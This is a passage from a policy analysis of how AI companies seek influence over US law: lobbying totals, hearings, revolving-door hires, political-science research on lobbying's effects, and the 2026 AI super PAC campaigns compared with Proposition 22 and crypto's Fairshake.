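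The last row overstates how fast the three AI companies' spending grew between the second and third quarters. POGO Investigates, the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, reports a rise of 22%, which is a better guide. That rise implies spending of about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own figures for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may be adding the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which companies with their own lobbyists already include in their totals.

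The labs' lobbying spending has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of federal lobbying, and Anthropic's first-quarter total rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.56 million in 2026. Meta's spending barely rose, however. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026. Older industries still spend more than the labs. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin alone spent $4.18 million in the second quarter of 2026, a million more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

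These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, roughly $1 for every $4,600 of its $16.3 billion in revenue. OpenAI's second-quarter total equals about 13 minutes of sales at its November run rate. The possible return is much larger. In the cold-storage case, the lab stood to lose up to $200 million. Lobbying that cost $2 million would pay for itself if it raised the lab's chance of escaping one judgment of that size by one percentage point.

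It is hard to tell how much of the money went on liability, preemption, personhood or AI welfare, because press summaries of the 2026 filings list none of them. Axios reports that Anthropic's topics in the first quarter included government procurement, supply chain risk, export controls and energy, while OpenAI's were copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. In the second quarter, Anthropic added AI safety standards and health care, and OpenAI added privacy. Gold reports that the labs also discussed antitrust in the third quarter.

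But these summaries are selective, and Anthropic's first-quarter list also included "legislation", which could mean almost any bill. A lab's lobbyists can therefore spend most of their time on a federal law to block state AI laws without the lab's filing mentioning it. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, says that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others are pushing for such a law.

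Federal totals also leave out a good deal of paid influence. In *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure includes some fees for work on other subjects, but it omits fees for a lot of advice that never enters the lobbying register. For instance, the defence company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on how to talk about AI, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it and so does not disclose the fees.

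### Expertise, drafts and former officials

Congressional offices are small, and the same few people may handle AI, farming and banking. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said "the demand for education about AI has shot through the roof." He said people in Congress also want ideas for how AI relates to other subjects, such as financial services. TurbineOne's chief executive told Bloomberg Government that much of the public cannot tell ChatGPT from Google's Gemini and that "there's a version of that" in government.

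A lab can easily meet this demand by sending the researchers who built the model. The office gets accurate information it would have trouble finding elsewhere, which benefits the public. It also gets the lab's view of which risks matter and which rules are practical. If the office then decides to write a bill, the lab can offer text, and everyone else may end up having to argue against that text.

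Anthropic circulated to lawmakers a draft federal bill with an imprecise clause on overriding state law. If a busy office had copied that clause into a bill before *Politico* published the draft, outsiders might never have learned who wrote it. Victims suing under state law could then have lost their claims because of a drafting error that the company did not defend.

Labs also hire people who know how government works. A former official knows which committee aide drafts the definitions and which arguments have already failed, and can probably still reach old colleagues by phone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, worked in the Clinton White House. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, went on to lead Anthropic's national security policy. Lobbying firms sell similar experience. BGR Group, whose clients include Nvidia, employs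 Dan Greenwood, who handled relations with Congress in the first Trump White House. BGR's revenue from AI-related work rose 107% in 2025.

These careers show that the labs have access, but not what they obtained with it. A more troubling possibility is that officials are lenient with a company they hope to join later. That would be very hard to document, since the official need never tell anyone.

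The Trump administration has also brought in executives as advisers. According to Issue One, a White House advisory council on AI includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts what members of a formal federal advisory committee say in that role, so their advice may never appear in a lobbying report.

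### Trade groups, think tanks and research

Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and take a position without putting their own names first. The AI Alliance, which asked for the open-source exceptions to SB 1047, includes universities as well as companies, so a legislator may trust it more than Meta alone. The sums can be small; TechNet, which represents many large technology companies, spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

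Companies can also pay for policy staff. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund fellowships through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI experts in Senate offices. The association chose the fellows, and the offices got technical help that Congress did not pay for. Critics worried that fellows working on AI bills would be reluctant to offend the companies that helped fund their salaries.

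The best-known dispute over think-tank money predates the current labs. New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, who was then Google's executive chairman, and from his family's foundation. In 2017 one of its teams, led by Barry Lynn, praised a European antitrust fine against Google, and New America soon parted with the team. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. New America's president denied this and said that Lynn had broken the organization's standards of openness and collegiality.

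When a donor funds research on AI, it is hard to tell whether the money changed the researchers' conclusions or went to people who already held them. A lab that wanted lighter liability could support scholars who already favored it, without dictating what they wrote, and their papers would be sincere. Readers who know who paid for a paper can at least look for work by people with other sources of money.

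### Framing the problem at Senate hearings

Hearings let a company try to influence what lawmakers think the problem is before anyone has proposed a remedy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

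Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then read their testimony for recurring ideas about AI and grouped the passages into themes. Two older theories guided the choice of themes. The sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power can work by changing what people believe their interests to be, and the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that early assumptions about a technology become hard to undo once money and habits depend on them.

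Three beliefs came up repeatedly among industry witnesses and senators:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped that it would one day help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without the caveat.
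- AI is unstoppable. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development to happen, although some experts had called for one. Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were witnesses at the same hearing.
- American companies are building AI that serves American values. Several witnesses and senators contrasted this with China, and industry witnesses used the contrast to argue for light regulation.

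Leach argues that these beliefs led senators to overlook harms AI was already causing and to treat strict regulation as futile or un-American. In one example that bears directly on liability, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules tend to put duties on whoever uses a model. In the cold-storage case, they would make it easier to blame the property manager, who has $30 million, and harder to blame the lab.

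The study gives better evidence that senators and companies shared these beliefs than that the senators got them from the companies. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie "is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who has long warned about the dangers. The cancer example fits Leach's argument better, since Altman did speak first. The study offers representative quotations rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how typical either case was.

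The industry's share of the witnesses also depends on how they are counted. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people. It classes eight only as technology industry, three of whom ran start-ups working on deepfakes. Three more combined industry with academic or research work, and two had left the industry. Some people in these last two groups, such as Bengio and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, were there to warn about what the labs were doing. It matters more for liability law that nobody on the list represented insurers, injured people or the lawyers who sue for them.

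Blumenthal still wanted to regulate the labs after the hearings. In September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a framework under which the government would license the most capable models and people could sue AI companies for harm. Altman had already asked the subcommittee for licensing. Congress did not pass the framework, so what happened to the proposal afterwards may have mattered more than the hearings.

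### Government reliance and threats to leave

A lab may gain leverage when government agencies come to depend on its models. Officials who use a model every day have a reason to oppose a law that would interrupt their access. The lab can also set conditions on how the government uses the model, and the government has more reason to accept them if no other company offers a good substitute.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 showed that the government's reliance on a lab can give each side leverage over the other. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department did not accept that a supplier could set such limits and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with other military contractors. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction, but the litigation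 continued.

The dispute also helps explain the lobbying figures. According to Axios, Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the central issue in the dispute, among the subjects the company raised with lawmakers. Its spending that quarter was more than four times that of a year earlier. At least part of the increase therefore reflects the company's trouble with the government rather than growing power.

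Companies can also threaten to withdraw a product. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Meta carried out a threat of this kind in February 2021, when it blocked news on Facebook in Australia because of a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments.

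Australia's case suggests that withdrawal works best when it quickly inconveniences voters and costs the company little. A lab would find it harder to leave a large, rich market over a liability law. Moving only its offices would not help much. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. A lab could escape such a law only by giving up its Californian customers. The warning may still influence legislators, even if it is legally unsound, because they may worry about losing jobs and tax revenue.

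### When the government or rivals push back

The clearest limit on the labs' power so far came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. The company's models went offline, and it had to negotiate to restore them, according to Axios. The government lifted the controls on the Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added more safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). The government also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model.

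Anthropic spent a record sum on lobbying in the quarter when this happened, and its lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The money did not prevent the order. It may have helped to end it, but the company also had to change its product. The department acted under powers it already had, so there was no bill for a friendly committee to delay or amend, and a lab's skill at influencing legislation is of little use in such cases.

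The same administration has treated other companies more gently. Issue One says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Axios suggests that when the White House decides most AI policy, donations to super PACs and to President Trump's new ballroom may achieve more than ordinary lobbying. If so, the table above covers one of the less important channels of influence, and a lab's relations with a few officials may matter more than the size of its policy staff.

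Other industries also lobby against the labs. Musicians and publishers already know what they could lose to AI, unlike the future victims of an AI accident. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to protect copyright from AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. The recording association's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said that the Trump administration had moved a long way toward the group's position between May and December.

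The labs also work against each other. In Illinois, Munis reports, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing bills on how to treat developers after a catastrophe. Anthropic has also given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. That gift is an exception to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

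Conflict of this kind often ends with no law. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that Congress now brings so many issues into the AI debate that there is "a lot of motion, but not always a lot of resolution". For the owner of the cold-storage plant, a deadlock in Congress would leave the existing negligence rules in place.

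## What research says about whether lobbying changes laws

Political scientists and economists have studied for decades whether money changes legislation, mostly in older industries. They have found that groups that spend more on lobbying win about as often as groups that spend less, yet companies seem to earn good returns on their lobbying. Both findings can be true, because a company with a lot at stake can profit from an increase in its chances of getting the law it wants, even if that increase is too small for most studies to detect.

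### Spending and success on 98 issues

Famous votes and scandals are a poor guide to ordinary lobbying, so Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to collect a fair sample of what lobbyists work on. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid rates for clinical social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", and followed each issue for four years.

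An organization's lobbying spending had almost no visible relationship with its success. The correlation between the two never rose above 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side that spent more won on 52% of the 64 issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could compare spending. They argue that if money bought influence, that side should win at least 60% of the time. With only 64 issues, however, chance could move the result by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so the data do not rule out a true win rate of 60%.

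The relationship may be weak because strong lobbying campaigns attract strong opponents. The team found a large imbalance of resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The much richer side won on six of the seven issues where it defended existing law, but on only five of the 12 where it wanted change. That success rate is about the same as the rate of change across all the issues, since the law changed on 40 of the 98.

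Coalitions also tend to mix rich and poor groups. Telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3% excise tax, but they recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organizations to give it a more sympathetic face. Every member of a coalition gets the same result, so a study that compares individual members will find that the poor ones did as well as the rich ones. (This coalition lost.)

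### Why a small effect can be worth paying for

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, the economist Karam Kang (2015) looked at what companies gain from lobbying as well as how often they win. She identified 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. She tracked each policy separately from the bill that contained it, because policies often move between bills. For example, an energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress then put the extension into its bailout of the financial industry, which passed.

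Only 45 of the 538 policies became law. Kang estimates that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing groups cancelled out some of each other's efforts. A group lobbying without competition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a particular group, so the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%.

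Companies do not disclose how much they spend on each policy, so Kang inferred the amounts behind these returns by assuming that every group keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring in no more than a dollar. If companies lobby out of habit or overrate their lobbyists, the true returns could be lower.

The arithmetic for an AI lab is similar. Suppose a proposed liability rule would cost a lab $500 million and has a 30% chance of becoming law. The expected cost is the loss multiplied by its probability, or $150 million. If the lab spends $2 million on lobbying and lowers the chance to 29%, the expected cost falls by $5 million, for an expected profit of $3 million. The lab would break even if lobbying lowered the chance by only 0.4 percentage points. At the price Kang estimated for energy policies, $2 million would buy a reduction of at most about 0.8 points, which is still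 worth $4 million. The lab's gain is not a saving for society as a whole. If the rule would have made the lab compensate people its systems had harmed, those people lose roughly what the lab gains.

An outsider could not see this effect, because if the rule failed, it would probably have failed without the lobbying too. To reliably detect a difference between 30% and 29%, a researcher would need around 33,000 bills that companies had lobbied against and as many similar bills that they had not. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues, so their findings are compatible with lobbying being very profitable.

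### What donations and connections buy

It is easier to measure whether money gets someone a meeting. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The supporters were all constituents who had given money to political campaigns. The group told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the other 127 only that they were constituents.

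About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, but the donors met more senior people. They saw the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for those described only as constituents. Because the group chose the offices at random, shared political views cannot easily explain the gap, as they could in a study that compared donors with everyone else. However, the percentages represent only eight and three offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about legislation, because only nine of the members later co-sponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups.

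Donors do not seem to get special treatment everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The different result may be because people have a legal right to request public records but not to meet with a member of Congress.

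Companies also pay for personal connections, such as those of the former officials whom labs and lobbying firms hire. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the value of a former aide's connections from that of their expertise. When a senator leaves office, former aides who are now lobbyists lose a contact in power but know as much about lawmaking as before. Using records from 1998 to 2008, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses were in the same party and chamber but stayed in office.

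When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their contract revenue, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Revenue fell almost immediately and did not recover. The loss was larger if the politician had sat on a powerful committee, and former aides to politicians outside the most powerful committees had no clear loss. Clients therefore pay a good deal for access to particular people. They may be right that this access changes laws, but the study measures only what they were willing to pay for it.

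### Helping allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they mainly bought votes, they would spend most of it on legislators who were undecided or opposed. In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered an explanation based on legislators having more goals than they have staff and time to pursue. Lobbyists give them a kind of subsidy of research, draft text and political intelligence, which lets them do more about a goal they already share with the lobbyist's client.

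A senator might already want a federal law to override state AI laws but have only one overworked aide to cover the subject. If a lab supplies draft text, answers to likely objections and a list of colleagues who might sign on, her opinion and how she would vote stay the same, but there is now a bill to vote on. Without the help, she might have neglected the issue.

The interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues fit this account well. About 40% of the people they identified as advocates on an issue were government officials. In one case, an outside group and a congressman's office drew up a list of members together, and the congressman and his staff then did the persuading. Having committee leaders and similar officials on a side was one of the few advantages that correlated with success, though weakly (0.18 at most).

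Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbying looks less like bribery, but it can still be unfair. A senator who wants strict liability for AI developers may find nobody able to lend her a comparable team of engineers and lawyers. Over time, legislators whose goals suit wealthy companies will get more done than equally sincere colleagues whose goals do not. The theory also takes legislators' goals as given, so it leaves open whether campaign money helped elect people with those goals.

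### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

A federal bill has to get past committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill faces five stages and has a 60% chance of surviving each, its chance of becoming law is about 8%. A lab that controlled the outcome of one stage could block the bill for certain, but could raise its chance of becoming law only to 13%.

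Existing law usually stayed in place. Of the 98 issues in the sample, 68 had seen no change after two years and 58 had seen none after four. Resources also seemed to help defenders of existing law for longer than they helped challengers. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated the effect of a side moving from relatively poor to relatively rich compared with its opponents, holding other factors constant. Defenders' chance of keeping existing law for two years rose from 76% to 94%, and challengers' chance of winning at least a modest change rose from 17% to 32%. By the end of the fourth year, the challengers' advantage had vanished, but defenders still had a weaker one.

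The American Clean Energy and Security Act was a 2009 climate bill that never became law. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. The finding covers only one bill, which may have failed for other reasons.

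On AI liability, labs only sometimes have the advantage of defending existing law. A lab fighting a strict liability proposal is defending current negligence rules. A lab that wants a federal safe harbour, or a federal law that overrides state laws, has the harder task of getting Congress to act. Once a state has passed a strict statute, the lab has to get it repealed or overridden, and the statute's supporters have the easier job. One way around this difficulty is to attach a provision to a larger bill that legislators feel they must pass, as the solar industry's allies did in 2008.

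### Whose preferences policy follows

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of unequal influence in American politics. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated how closely the outcomes followed the preferences of middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of interest groups.

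The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' preferences dropped to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, while economic elites and business groups have a lot. Some journalists took this to mean that the United States is an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion.

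Bashir (2015) objects that Gilens and Page's method cannot reliably separate the influence of average and affluent Americans, because the two groups usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When Bashir ran the same kind of analysis on simulated data in which average citizens had a substantial effect (about 0.4), it found essentially no effect in more than a fifth of the trials. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average Americans got their way about as often as the affluent did. The full model explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

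Gilens (2016) replied in *Simulating representation*, calling the simulation the most novel part of Bashir's paper. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) criticizes the common practice of studying only the issues on which income groups disagree. This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in parts of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. Enns argues that this practice has led researchers to the wrong conclusions about whose preferences policy reflects.

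These disputes are mostly about ordinary citizens and largely don't challenge the estimate for interest groups. But that estimate is weak evidence about lobbying, because it reflects which side the groups took rather than what they did, and some groups may have backed changes that were already likely to happen.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Companies spend most on lobbying where they expect a contest, so a heavily lobbied bill may fail because it was always going to be difficult to pass. Lobbying can then look useless or even harmful when it actually helped. Kalla and Broockman describe the same problem with donations. If donors give mainly to legislators who already agree with them, donations will appear to buy support that those legislators would have given anyway. Donations that work may also appear to do nothing if they go mainly to doubtful legislators.

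Successful opposition can also leave almost no evidence, because a legislator who expects a fight with a large company may never introduce the bill. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) warns that banning lobbying could still change policy substantially despite her small estimates, since the presence of interest groups in Washington might keep some proposals off the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing law may already reflect victories that wealthy groups won years earlier. For instance, a bank that stops a reform of student loans may be protecting an arrangement that bankers helped to design.

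Most studies also record whether a proposal passed but include little about how its wording changed before the vote. Many researchers would therefore count a lab as defeated if a liability bill it opposed passed, even if the lab had won a generous safe harbour in the bill.

Federal agencies keep better records than Congress because they publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. Even so, some studies that Tran and colleagues review find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while others find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. One analysis of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, perhaps to protect themselves in court. Finding a company's name in the official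 explanation of an AI rule is therefore poor evidence that the company changed the rule.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The main studies above cover 1981 to 2013, before today's labs had any lobbyists, and nearly all concern Congress. Newer research on AI, such as Leach's study of Senate hearings, mostly describes attempts at influence rather than estimating how much those attempts changed any law.

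The advantage of blocking should carry over to AI, because it comes from the structure of Congress, not any particular industry. Kang's reasoning about returns probably does too, since the labs have at least as much at stake as energy companies. Her exact figures may not carry over, because oil companies know from long experience what a tax or drilling rule will cost them, while a lab can only guess at the damages its future systems might cause.

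The president's position also seems likely to affect whether AI laws pass. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing law had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Presidents may push for changes they already expect to pass, which would exaggerate the effect. But the gap is much larger than the one between rich and poor defenders, so White House support may help a lab that wants a new federal law more than a bigger lobbying budget would.

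The finding that money makes little difference is the least safe to apply to AI law, because it depends on opponents lobbying too. Opponents do organize on copyright, and plaintiffs' lawyers may on liability, but future accident victims cannot. Business can also beat organized opponents, as it did against labour unions on nine of the eleven issues where they clashed in the 98-issue study. AI law is also new, so established groups have fewer old bargains to defend.

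Bills on AI personhood and welfare are even less like the evenly matched contests that Baumgartner and colleagues usually found, because few paid opponents have a stake in them. But a lab might also have little reason to spend money on such a bill, unless the wording affected who pays for damage caused by the lab's systems.

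## Technology money in elections: gig work, crypto and AI

Companies that cannot persuade sitting lawmakers can try to replace them, or can ask voters to pass a law directly. Ride-hailing firms paid for a California ballot measure in 2020, cryptocurrency firms spent heavily on congressional races in 2024, and AI companies and their investors did the same in 2026. The ride-hailing measure passed. Crypto firms also got a law they wanted, though it is less clear that their election spending was the reason. The AI investors who wanted lighter regulation mostly lost.

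### Proposition 22 and the status of drivers

In 2019 California's legislature passed AB 5, which made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. The law treats workers as employees unless the company proves that it does not control how they work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that they have an independent trade. A ride-hailing company would struggle to show that driving passengers falls outside its usual business. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and workers' compensation. Employers must also usually pay for harm their employees cause on the job, but are much less often liable for a contractor's mistakes.

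After failing to win an exemption from AB 5, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash committed $90 million to a ballot measure that would create one. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers. Both companies threatened to suspend service in California, but an appeals court put the order on hold before they did. By election day the companies, joined by Instacart and Postmates, had spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as the labour unions and other opponents. Proposition 22 passed with about 59% of the vote.

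The measure made app-based drivers independent contractors and gave them a smaller set of benefits, including insurance against accidents at work and a health subsidy for those who drove enough hours. It also guaranteed them 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. In 2021 the state minimum for large employers was $14 an hour, so the guarantee was $16.80. A driver logged in for ten hours, six of them on trips, would be guaranteed $100.80, plus 30 cents a mile for expenses. An employee paid for all ten hours would be owed at least $140, plus the necessary costs of running the car.

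Opponents challenged the measure in court, and in August 2021 a trial judge ruled that it violated the state constitution, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule in July 2024, holding that voters, like the legislature, can make law on workers' compensation. The companies kept treating drivers as contractors throughout the litigation.

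Proposition 22 also requires a seven-eighths majority of the legislature to amend it, so a single expensive campaign produced a rule that later legislators can hardly change. They can still make deals that leave it in place, and in 2025 they let drivers form unions while remaining contractors. The same deal cut the insurance that ride-hailing companies must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per injured person. Voters did not vote on that cut, although it could cost a badly hurt passenger hundreds of thousands of dollars.

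Money does not always win ballot measures. In 2022 online gambling companies spent more than $150 million on a California measure to legalize their business and lost by more than four to one, after Native American tribes with casinos paid for a large campaign against it. The ride-hailing companies faced much poorer opponents and offered a service that many voters used. AI companies might currently have more trouble winning ballot measures. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026.

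### Fairshake in 2024

Crypto companies wanted federal laws that would settle which rules applied to them, and they wanted fewer hostile legislators. They worked mainly through Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded largely by the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent about $130 million on congressional races in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's strategy as amassing a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supporting allies or potential allies in both parties.

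Fairshake first spent about $10 million, as a warning, on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary. The advertisements did not mention crypto, and Porter came third. In the autumn it spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who both won.

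After Brown lost, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". It also claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the network inflates such figures by giving relatively small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026 Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

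Brown's 2024 and 2026 races are an unusually good test of the claim that Fairshake beat him. In 2024 he lost by less than four percentage points while Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11, so he did much better than his party. In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. He faced a different opponent, and the national mood had turned sharply toward the Democrats. If $64 million could not overcome that mood, the $40 million spent in 2024 may not have been decisive either, though in a race that close it could have been.

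In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. The crypto industry needed some Democratic votes because Republicans held 53 seats, seven short of the number needed to end debate.

Three facts make it harder to credit Fairshake's money with the law. Seventy-one House Democrats had voted for a broader crypto bill in May 2024, before most of the spending. The new president strongly supported the industry, and Fairshake had stayed out of the presidential race. Gallego, whom Fairshake had helped, was one of nine Senate Democrats who withdrew their support for the stablecoin bill in May 2025 until they got changes. Fairshake probably made Democrats more comfortable voting yes and more worried about voting no, but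 nobody can say how many of the 18 would have voted differently without it.

### The AI networks of 2026

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, closely copied the crypto model. Its founders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it, with strong support from Anthropic. Both networks ran separate super PACs for each party. Meta paid for its own committees, which worked mostly in state politics.

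| Campaign | Main donors | Reported money | Aim | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25M each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25M) | About $100M at launch; $28.4M spent by mid-October; just over $20M left after the election | Light regulation and one federal law overriding state AI laws | Alex Bores lost his primary; its candidates lost all three competitive general-election races |
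| Public First | Anthropic ($40M to a linked nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1M) | Around $30M spent in primaries (inferred) | Binding safety rules for frontier labs | Bores lost; its Democrats won in November and most of its Republicans lost |
| Meta's committees | Meta ($65M, less $25M refunded) | $40M after refunds | State and federal candidates friendly to AI | No overall count |

The table draws on Stan, Sledge and Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) and Anastasakos's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Public First's figure is the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two networks had spent in primaries, minus an estimate for Leading the Future. Reports covering the last weeks of the campaign were due on December 3, so the final totals may differ a little.

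Leading the Future's numbers do not add up to its $100 million launch fund. Some donors may have promised money they never gave, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge also found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

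By September 2026, the press had reported that Anthropic had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, double the amount it announced in February. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, so the company can argue that its corporate funds did not pay for attacks on candidates. But the gift may have helped the election work indirectly, because a nonprofit with $40 million for advocacy can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

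Meta gave $45 million to a national super PAC and $20 million to a California group, which together refunded $25 million in July and August. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The two groups supported candidates in both parties, especially in states that were considering AI laws or pauses on data centres. Published counts of AI election money mostly cover Congress, so Meta's results are hard to compare with those of the other networks.

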